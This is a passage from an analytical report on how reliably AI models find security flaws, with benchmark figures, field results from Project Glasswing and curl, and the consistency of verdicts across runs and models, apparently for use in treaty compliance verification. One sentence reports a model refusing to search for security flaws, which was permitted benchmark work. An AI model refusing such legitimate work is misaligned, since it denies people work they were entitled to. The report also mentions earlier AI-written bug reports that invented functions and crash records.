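*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 real flaws in 290 projects. For each flaw, the models received a general description of that class of weakness and had to name the files that contained it. The best model scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and for 38% of the flaws no model located any of the right files. Even with the description, scores fell as projects grew and as the relevant code became more spread out. The test was harsh because the models had only 15 commands per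 project. The models also searched the repaired version of each project, where the right answer was to report nothing, and a compliance audit needs this kind of check. Some of the models that were good at finding flaws still named files after the flaw had been fixed.

### Safe code that looks faulty

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) also tests how models treat safe code that looks suspicious, which matters to an innocent company. It labels 676 real flaws in 26 deliberately insecure Python web applications and adds 120 decoys. In one decoy, a login function passes whatever the user types into a database query. This is a classic security hole, but here the database library automatically makes the input safe.

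| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 79% |
| Grok 4.20 | 26% | 93% |
| Semgrep (traditional analyser) | 18% | 21% |

These applications total only about 20,000 lines, so size cannot explain why the models missed half the flaws. Some of the misses came from failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 returned usable results for only 19 of the 26 applications, and the scoring counts every flaw in the other seven as a miss. An AI verifier that ran out of time would have to answer "unsure".

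The breadth of the task probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 82% of the Java flaws above when the prompt named one type at a time, but in *RealVuln* it had to look for all types at once. The *RealVuln* labels are also strict, since missing login checks count as flaws even where the makers of a teaching application left them out on purpose. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributes.

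*RealVuln* comes from a company that sells a security scanner, and that scanner ranked first, with 81% recall and 39% precision. The company has published its labels and raw outputs so that others can check them. It reports that scanning 100,000 lines cost between $8 and $136, depending on the model, which is in line with the costs in *PROBE*.

The test contains decoys, but its main results give precision, which counts flagged decoys together with all other mistaken reports. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has measured the false positive rate directly. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a set of nearly 10,000 scored code samples, about half of them safe. The builders tested leading models on each sample and discarded the samples that models easily got right.

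When simply asked to classify the code, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 92.5% of the safe samples as vulnerable and missed 0.9% of the vulnerable ones. Claude Opus 5 flagged 41.5% and missed 5.2%. When the prompt required proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, Claude Opus 5 flagged 25% and missed 17%. None of the 12 models kept both rates below 10% with either prompt.

Error rates on ordinary code would be much lower, because the builders selected the samples to fool models. The models also had to answer in one pass, without tools, and an agent that could check its first answer might do better. AWS doubts this, because an agent can confirm a flaw by exploiting it but has no equivalent way to confirm that code is safe.

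The models did worst when the safeguard was outside the code, such as a network setting that blocked the attack. They detected the suspicious lines but did not account for the setting. An auditor of training runs would face this problem constantly, because it has to read the code and the run's settings together.

### Scores of newer models

Several companies tested newer models on whole projects during 2026. Hasan's *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* gives a later ranking by the *RealVuln* team, in which GPT-5.5 leads the general models. Sinanan-Singh's *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (2026) reports a test by the data company Appen on small web applications. Ubl and Dodds's *DeepsecBench* (2026) describes a test by the web-hosting company Vercel. That test starts from 50 files in a codebase that Vercel keeps secret to prevent models from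 reciting memorized answers. The table compares these results with the best one from *PROBE*.

| Test | Known flaws | Best general model | Its recall | Recall of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | about 700 | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% |
| Sinanan-Singh | 141 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 62% |
| Ubl and Dodds | 231 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 6% |
| Paina and colleagues | 2,457 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | not tested |

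Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, 52% and 6% on different tests. Recall evidently depends on the test as much as on the model, so neither party to an agreement should accept a recall figure from somebody else's benchmark. Effort explains some of the gap. On Vercel's test, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after about 20 minutes and $8 even at its highest setting, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran for two and a half hours, cost $128 and found 28% of the known flaws.

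GPT-5.6 Sol had 31% recall and 96% precision, so it missed more than two thirds of the known flaws, but nearly everything it reported was real. That run took 3 hours 39 minutes and cost $56. Ubl and Dodds estimate that scanning a full production codebase would cost more than $5,000. Vercel sells access to these models, so it has a commercial interest in people running such scans.

Anthropic's Fable refused to look for security flaws, so neither Appen nor Vercel could score it. Two states would have to make sure that the model they choose will perform this task.

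Newer models have improved quickly at a related task, finding vulnerabilities in code changes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol found 76% of the known vulnerabilities in a set of changes and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same agent software and reasoning setting as GPT-6 Sol, found 56%. Reviewing a change is easier than auditing a whole codebase, so these percentages don't apply to whole-codebase audits, but the improvement suggests that the whole-codebase scores in the table already understate what the best models can do.

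The review *SoK* (November 2026) is more positive still, concluding that language-model systems now find and confirm real vulnerabilities with "expert correctness". Projects such as Anthropic's Glasswing have also found serious flaws that people had overlooked for years. These results are compatible with low recall, because a system can be right about nearly everything it reports, including flaws no expert had noticed, and still miss most of the flaws on a given list.

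*SWE-Test* (2026) goes further and argues that recall against a fixed list of flaws is a biased measure, because such a list is never complete. This is a fair objection to using recall to rank security tools, but it applies less to compliance, where the question is whether the model found the particular breach that was there.

The kind of flaw a breach resembles may therefore matter more than the overall averages. In Appen's test, the 21 models found on average 87% of the passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code, which a text search can often locate. They found 29% of the flaws that let users bypass permission checks and 18% of those in the handling of login sessions. To find a missing permission check, a model has to work out where the check should have been. A script that starts a training run without logging it is the same kind of flaw, because the model has to notice that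 the logging code is missing.

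## How often are models right when they audit real software?

When a model audits real software, maintainers can check whether each of the model's reports is correct. This measures precision without relying on the incomplete answer keys that distorted the code review scores.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest trial of this kind. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for fear of misuse, so they could search their own software for security flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published running totals for that part of the work.

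### From candidates to confirmed flaws

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May. A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. The model rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical, the top two of four severity levels.

Security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They tried to reproduce each problem and gave it their own severity rating. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and rated 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

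The lower figure combines two judgements, whether a flaw existed and how severe it was. The model was right that a flaw existed 90.6% of the time. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 69%, were high or critical. The model was considerably better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

Even so, 90.6% is far above the 18% to 26% that Claude Code scored on current projects with an older and smaller model, although the two tests differ in many ways. Some partners had similar results with their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

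### Most candidates remain unchecked

The 1,752 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the total that outside firms had reviewed by May, at all severity levels, as 1,900. Subtracting the 1,752 leaves only about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates that the model had rated medium or low, fewer than 1% of them. (The subtraction is approximate, because Anthropic checked a few of the 1,752 itself.)

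The same subtraction suggests that about 140 of those 150 were valid, so the totals give no sign that lower-rated candidates were less likely to be valid. But 150 is a small sample, and whoever picked them may have started with the most convincing. Lower-rated candidates probably also include more cases where it is debatable whether a security problem exists.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This is reasonable if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the critical candidates, or with those that were easiest to reproduce, the projection is too high.

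The totals had grown by November. The table compares Help Net Security's figures for May with those on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the project.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

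Of the 4,476 findings reviewed between the two dates, 95.7% were valid. The improvement could come from better models, since the totals include findings from several versions of Claude, or from a change in which findings went to the reviewers.

The firms had still reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The model's precision would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were wrong and 99% if every one were right. Neither extreme is plausible, but only a random sample of reviewed cases would narrow the range much. With an AI verifier, the two parties could easily agree to check a random sample of its flags from a trial run.

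### Duplicates, withdrawals and missing fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the most persistent critic of these figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger, which had an entry for 7,349 of the 37,966 findings. Of these entries, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn and 217 had the status "fixed". Garrity asks how the true-positive rate could have risen to 94.2% with so many duplicates and withdrawals. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it has a commercial reason to seek attention on this subject, but its counts match the ledger.

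The answer to Garrity's question is mostly a matter of definitions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. In the ledger, a duplicate is a second entry for the same bug, and a withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a known issue, or a record that Anthropic edited and entered again, so neither total is a count of false alarms. Even if the firms had wrongly confirmed all 419 withdrawn entries, the rate would fall only from 94% to 88%.

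Duplicates do matter if someone uses the number of findings to measure how much the model found. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November after discovering how many of its reports described the same bugs. In an inspection, a model could similarly flag one badly written function ten times, and the inspectors might mistake the flags for ten violations.

Garrity also treats the small number of fixes as a failure. *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison by KIberblick, a German website that runs its own small AI scanning service, points out that Anthropic counts 629 fixes. That total includes every fix that maintainers released after receiving a report, while the figure of 217 covers only the ledger entries marked as fixed.

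Both numbers are poor measures of accuracy because they depend heavily on how much time maintainers have. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A fix shows that somebody accepted the report, so the share of reports fixed gives a minimum for precision, but a very low one. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a running count from another security company, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. The projects have merged fixes for 466 of them, and the rest could be right or wrong.

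Anthropic attributes the gap between candidates and reports to a shortage of people, writing in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked" on its human capacity to validate findings. It did not reply to a request for comment on VulnCheck's review, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On its dashboard, Anthropic concedes that the outside firms can be wrong in either direction and that their verdicts are only "one proxy" for the impact of the work.

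VulnCheck's evidence that Claude overstates severity is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). These findings may not be typical, because maintainers tend to give a rating only when they publish an advisory. But the outside firms Anthropic had engaged also thought the model exaggerated severity, and KIberblick notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers find the ratings inflated.

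### Forty-five reports about curl

VulnCheck's other evidence against the 94.2% comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented in unusual detail what happened when models audited it.

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering open-source maintainers a faster option, in which they can receive a model's reports directly, with no human review (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). The curl project enrolled, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity.

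When VulnCheck wrote its review a few days later, the curl team had published 34 of the reports. The team had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and it had not yet decided on the other nine. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's initial verdicts on all 45 reports.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (low severity) | 5 |
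| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

(Only five are left of the six that the team had accepted earlier, so it apparently changed its mind about at least one.)

In this scan, 11% of the model's findings were vulnerabilities, and 91% were real problems of some kind. The second figure is almost the same as the 90.6% in Project Glasswing's first results. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but that the model was far too quick to classify problems as vulnerabilities.

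The curl verdicts don't refute the 94.2% figure, although VulnCheck suggests they might. No outside firm had filtered these reports, nearly all were in the lowest severity class, and Anthropic's rate also counts real bugs that a project considers outside its security concerns. The verdicts are more useful as evidence about the candidates nobody has reviewed, many of which the model also rated medium or low. If those candidates resemble the curl reports, most are real bugs but few are vulnerabilities.

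Some of the 36 would have counted as vulnerabilities a few months earlier. The curl team had gradually raised its threshold for calling a problem a low-severity vulnerability, because it was overwhelmed with reports of problems that no user was likely to encounter. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received from all sources were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch. The stricter threshold and the scanner's tendency to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities both contributed to the rise, but Stenberg's figures don't show how much each contributed.

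The one completely wrong report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

The scanner also finds serious flaws. An Anthropic employee used it to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, according to Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of his security posts. In rare circumstances, the vulnerability could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

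The model's mistakes also differed from those of a year or so earlier. Curl used to receive AI-written reports about functions that did not exist, with invented records of crashes. On 1 February 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports, partly because of the burden of refuting the false ones. Stenberg writes that such false reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that many reports now include a working demonstration of the problem. The models now usually get the facts right, and their mistakes are mostly about whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Stenberg adds that human reporters have always struggled with these judgments too.

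### A true fact and a wrong verdict

A bug is a program doing something it shouldn't, and it is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to do harm. To judge this, a reviewer needs to know how people use the program, who controls its inputs and what it is supposed to protect, and much of this information is not in the code.

Zorz (2026) interviews Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. Stöckli gives the example of a function that runs whatever command it receives. Some libraries provide such a function on purpose, while in others this behavior is an unintended side effect and therefore a vulnerability, though an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function. The code could be identical in all these cases, so GitHub's agents begin an audit by listing a project's components, the points where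 data enters and what most of them are meant to do, and only then look for flaws.

The curl reports often missed this kind of context. Models tried strange combinations of options until something unexpected happened, then reported the result as a vulnerability. The behaviour was real, but either no sensible application would combine those options, or an application that did would fail so obviously that its developer would notice at once.

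An AI verifier could make the same mistake about a training log. Suppose an agreement requires every training run to leave a complete log, and the verifier discovers that the logging program silently drops records when the disk is full. It reproduces the loss on a full test disk and concludes that the company broke the rule. The bug is real, but if the disk never filled up during an actual run, every run left a complete log and the company kept the rule.

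When a scanner makes this mistake, curl's maintainers can read the report, see that the bug is real and reject the label. The inspecting party would receive only the word "false" and couldn't tell whether the model had misread the code or misapplied the rule. The parties could distinguish these errors by having the model answer two questions, such as "can this code lose log records?" and "did any run lose them?". The additional true-or-false answer would leak at most one more bit.

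How well the 11% figure applies to compliance depends on the rule. Deciding whether a training run used more than 10^25 operations takes much less judgement than deciding whether a bug is a security risk, but deciding whether a training method is "novel" takes at least as much. Curl's team settles doubtful reports partly by checking how it judged recent ones, and a model could have learned from the many such decisions the team has published. A new agreement would have no past decisions in its first year, so in this respect it would be a harder case than curl.

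Curl was also a hard case because people have been searching it for flaws for decades. Few obvious flaws are left, so a larger share of what a scanner reports will be trivial or wrong. The same would be true of an audit of a company that had carefully kept an agreement.

### People who filter the findings

Some field audits report impressive results because people remove most of the model's output before anyone else sees it. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

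According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, which took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Many of the rest were duplicates rather than errors, so the pilot is weak evidence about the model's precision. It does show how much work it takes to turn a model's raw output into a report that somebody can act on. According to Stöckli, GitHub's security team has a fix rate of 95% for reports from its own AI audits, but a person also validates each of those reports, so the rate reflects the work of the model and the researchers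 together.

Checking findings can also cost far more than scanning for them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, review by security engineers came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

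States could easily afford human reviewers, but a confidential inspection leaves no one suitable for the job. The inspecting party isn't allowed to see the code, and the inspected party has a strong incentive to reject a correct accusation. Open-source maintainers are more trustworthy judges because they want to fix real flaws, although an exhausted maintainer also has some reason to dismiss a doubtful report. Unless the parties agree on a neutral reviewer who can see the code, the relevant error rate for an AI verifier is the one that remains after the model's own checks, without human review.

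### The flaws that nobody reported

Field audits cannot measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. The curl team accepted five of the vulnerabilities the scanner reported, and the scanner's precision was 11% regardless of how many the code contained. Its recall was 50% if there were ten and 1% if there were 500.

A short list of findings can wrongly suggest that code is nearly free of flaws. Garrity recounts that Mythos's first scan of curl, in spring 2026, reported five vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed one. Anthropic's scanner later found the serious flaw in file uploads, and then the five minor ones. If the serious flaw already existed in the spring, the first scan missed it, and nobody could have known that from the scan's results.

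Impressions from the field also leave out the flaws that models miss. Stöckli considers language models especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing from one function but present in similar ones. Yet the models in Appen's benchmark missed most of the flaws that let users bypass permission checks. Stöckli bases his judgement on the flaws that his team's agents have found, and the team cannot count the rest.

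Field audits don't give the false positive rate either. Four of the curl reports described no real bug, but nobody counted the bug-free code that the model did not flag.

Comparing two searches gives an estimate of recall without a list of flaws. Suppose one search finds 100 real flaws, a second finds 50, and 10 of them are the same. The first search found 10 of the second one's 50, or 20%, which suggests that it found about 20% of all the flaws and that the code contains roughly 500. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If both use the same model, or models that behave similarly, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, and the estimated recall will be too high. Stenberg already sees a sign of this at curl, where several people run the same tools and send in the same findings.

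## Would a second run or a different model reach the same verdict?

Two rival states are unlikely to trust a single model. Each may suspect the other of training its model to overlook or invent breaches, so each may want to run its own on the same records and compare verdicts. If the verdicts differ, one model may be biased or mistaken. The difference may also be due to chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can answer differently when run again on the same files, as happened with some answers in Rowstron's trial of *Agentic Witnessing*. The parties therefore can't conclude much from a disagreement between two models until they know how often each model's verdict changes between runs.

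Random variation would also disrupt Cankaya's proposed system, which releases a result only when all its machines agree. Engineers could fix the random choices in advance so that every machine makes the same ones. But the parties would then be unable to see whether different random choices would have changed the verdict.

### The same model, run again

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran one system ten times on the same version of Pillow, a Python image library. An ordinary program first listed 8,115 places in the code that resembled past vulnerabilities, and a small model, GPT-5 mini, then judged each one.

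The model flagged a similar number of places as faulty in each run, between 125 and 147, but not always the same places. Over the ten runs it flagged 243 different places. It flagged only 56 of them in every run, and 55 in just one.

Even so, the model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93% of the 8,115 places. That figure is high mainly because most of the places were easy to dismiss. The model was much less consistent on the flagged places, and an accusation would usually rest on one of those.

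The model judged about six places at a time, and when one verdict in a group changed between runs, others in the group tended to change too. Several flags from one session are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from separate sessions.

Agents that choose where to look seem to vary more. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes three runs of a simple scanner, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a 50,000-line Java application. The runs produced 45, 47 and 47 findings, including duplicates, but only 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared in all three. The share was 25% with a Claude Opus model. Contrast sells a competing kind of security product, but Wu and colleagues also found much less overlap between runs with OpenAI's Codex security scanner on Pillow, and *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model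 it tested gave consistent results across three repetitions.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains that long tasks are hard to repeat because two runs follow the same path only if every random choice is the same in both. If each choice has at most a 99% chance of repeating, a run with 100 choices has at most a 37% chance of repeating exactly (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a run with 500 choices has less than a 1% chance. Different paths can still lead to the same verdict. The paper recommends using fixed rules to sort the files and limiting the number of steps. Assigning every file to a session, which raised recall in *PROBE*, would probably make an audit more repeatable too.

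Correct findings seem to recur more often than doubtful ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. As the answer key, they used warnings from a traditional analyser sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the key, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

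Repeating the audit would remove many doubtful reports, but some errors recur in every run. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query. The function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was missing from the answer key, but the researchers think the models were probably right.

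A model can also miss the same flaws on repeated runs. On the largest application, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 gave identical results in five runs, each time missing every flaw of one type listed in the answer key.

### A different model on the same code

In a test by the security company Echo, different models found mostly different vulnerabilities. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), Echo gave three popular open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three models followed the same procedure and together produced 446 raw findings. Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach (Mitchell, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, 2026). Of the 121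 distinct issues left, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

For example, only Mythos reported that a small malformed input could crash any service that used a certain library. GLM-5.3 missed the flaw because it never opened the relevant code, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it was looking for a different kind of attack when it read that code (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*).

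Each model ran only once per project, so Echo's results cannot distinguish differences between models from chance variation between runs. A second run of Mythos might also have missed much of what the first one found. Echo sells a service that runs several models, which gives it a reason to emphasise the disagreement.

Agreement among the models did not guarantee that a problem was real either. All three agreed on eight of the raw findings, and filtering removed seven of them.

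Contrast Security's figure of 5% agreement is weaker evidence. Three scanners examined the 50,000-line application and produced 59 distinct findings, three of which appeared on all three lists. Two of the scanners used the same model, so the comparison is partly between sets of instructions. One scanner returned only eight findings, so agreement could not have exceeded 14%. The published counts also conflict. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, or 63 in total, but 59 distinct findings with three on every list would require at least 65.

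Galea Curmi and Wilde made a larger comparison in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), running 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Together, the runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them (60%) over its two runs, and only 38 (14%) were found by just one model.

That 14% is much lower than Echo's 83%, but a second model is much more likely to find any given flaw when there are 24 models instead of three. The models also received the same list of about 150 files, which would have reduced differences in where they looked.

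Their repeat runs provide the baseline that Echo's study lacks. When the same combination ran twice, 35% to 83% of its confirmed flaws appeared in both runs. If two states' models shared half their findings, they might therefore disagree no more than two runs of one model would.

The Pillow experiment supports this. Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 places to six other models. One run of GPT-5 mini flagged 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 flagged, close to the 79% overlap between two GPT-5 mini runs. Models from other companies differed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 8 places and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 36, while GPT-5 mini averaged 134. Much of that gap may come from how much evidence each model requires before it flags a flaw. If so, tighter definitions in the instructions could make the models agree more often.

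Models can also list different issues and still reach the same verdict. *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes giving the same program to three models, which reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. The issues and severity ratings differed, but all three models concluded that the program had problems that should be fixed.

An AI verifier would similarly answer "false" about a company with dozens of breaches, whichever ones it found. A company with a single breach is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on one finding. GPT-5 mini judged places in Pillow's code that included five vulnerabilities the maintainers later fixed. A typical run flagged one of the five, and the ten runs together flagged four. If one of those five had been the only breach, a single run would usually have missed it.

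### When both models are wrong

Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they tend to fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate ones. Two states that each picked the best model available would probably get better verdicts, but those verdicts would be less independent.

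Taking a majority vote among models does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

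Using models from different developers only partly protects against shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four missed the same six. The sample is too small to show how much the two companies' models share errors beyond chance. But the models gave their shared wrong answers confidently, so a rule that trusted confident agreement would have accepted them.

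Exam questions often contain a tempting wrong option but code does not, so these percentages will not transfer to an audit. Models can still fail together on code, as when Codex and Claude Code both missed the memory leak behind the unfamiliar function name `nlmsg_new`. Compliance verdicts are also usually limited to "true" or "false", and when they are, two models that are wrong about the same case always give the same verdict.

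### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose two states each have a model that finds 60% of violations. If the models' misses are independent, both models will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of violations. Accepting a flag from either model therefore catches 84% of violations, while requiring a flag from both catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

Shared blind spots change both figures. Suppose both models always miss the same 20% of violations and each finds 60% overall, which is 75% of the rest. If their remaining misses are independent, accepting a flag from either model catches 75% of all violations, and requiring a flag from both catches 45%. The table shows how the two figures converge as the blind spot grows.

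| Violations that neither model can recognise | Recall if either flag counts | Recall if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 36% |
| 20% | 75% | 45% |
| 30% | 69% | 51% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row the second model adds nothing, because it finds exactly what the first one finds.

The same calculation applies to false accusations. Suppose each of two models wrongly flags a compliant party 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the risk of a false accusation is almost 10% when a flag from either model is enough, and 0.25% when both must flag. If both models make the same mistakes, the risk is 5% under either rule. The inspected party will prefer to require both flags, and the inspecting party will prefer to accept either. Neither can tell how much protection its preferred rule gives without measuring how often both models are wrong on the same case.

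The parties could instead treat any disagreement between the two models as "unsure". If each model catches 60% of violations and their misses are independent, both would catch 36% of violations, both would miss 16%, and the remaining 48% would end as "unsure".

A variation on this rule is to run one model several times and accept only consistent answers. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested this on warnings from traditional analysers in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. They had a model judge several times whether each warning was a real bug or a false alarm, then checked whether the verdicts agreed. For one of the three test collections, they added a step in which the model read the reasoning from every run before choosing a verdict.

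With these checks, mid-tier models such as OpenAI's o4-mini caught at least 98% of real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms an analyser had raised in every collection.

The published summary does not give the share of warnings on which the runs disagreed. An AI verifier using this rule would have to answer "unsure" for those warnings.

The task was also easier than an audit, since every warning pointed the model to a particular place. In one collection, o4-mini could often identify the public test cases even after the researchers had disguised them. The researchers therefore rely mainly on another collection, whose answers they worked out by hand and never published.

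A consistency check removes errors that vary between runs, but it would have kept the false report about the printed database query, which came up 25 times out of 25. Klieber and colleagues also asked the model to write a program that would trigger the bug, and a validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm. A program that passed the check was therefore strong evidence of a real flaw. To test a logging rule in a similar way, the AI verifier could start a short training run inside the sealed computer and see whether a log appeared.

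Second opinions have done less well on real software. Contrast Security had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 vote on 523 findings. The panel confirmed 15% and left 57% for further analysis. Engineers then reviewed the confirmed findings and found that half were false positives. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, each model reviewed its own findings in a separate session. This removed many false reports, but also about a tenth of the real problems the models had found.

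Extra runs are most useful for finding what earlier runs missed. On Pillow, three runs of GPT-5 mini found on average 76% of everything that ten runs found, and five runs found 86%. But if a flag in any one run counts against a company, extra runs also add false positives. If a model wrongly flags a compliant company in 5% of runs, independently each time, ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one false flag. The parties would have to agree on the number of runs beforehand, or the inspecting side could keep asking for more until one produced a flag.

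### Estimating what both auditors missed

The overlap between two searches, used earlier to estimate recall, can also suggest how many flaws both auditors missed. Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one auditor finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 10 = 200. The two lists contain 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain unseen. With only 10 flaws in common, chance alone makes this estimate rough, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 110 to 270.

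The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that the code doesn't change between them. Even if the auditors work separately, their searches aren't fully independent when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the code has 100 easy flaws, which each auditor finds 50% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each auditor finds 5% of the time. Each auditor finds about 55 flaws, about 25 of which the other also finds, so the formula estimates a total of about 120 flaws instead of 200.

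The estimate leaves out flaws that neither auditor can recognise. Wu and colleagues used a version of the method for repeated searches, which infers how many findings remain unseen from the number that appear in only one or two runs. They estimated that their system would eventually flag about 302 places in Pillow, and that ten runs had found 80% of them. But maintainers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and 16 of them never reached the model because the program that selected the places had not listed them or had filtered them out. More runs could not have found those 16, and the estimate of 302 does not include them.

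Other errors raise the estimate. If 20 of the first auditor's 50 findings and 10 of the second's 40 are false alarms, with none in common, each auditor has found 30 real flaws and the correct estimate is 90, not 200. Treating two differently worded reports of the same flaw as separate flaws also raises the estimate, because it makes the overlap look smaller. Someone has to confirm and match the findings first, which is difficult when only the models may see the code.

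The method also needs some overlap between the two models' findings. If both models search a company's code and find no breach, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The parties could apply it to ordinary bugs in the same code to estimate how thoroughly the models had searched, but a breach that a developer had hidden would be harder to find than an ordinary bug.

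## Can a model tell whether code does what its documents say?

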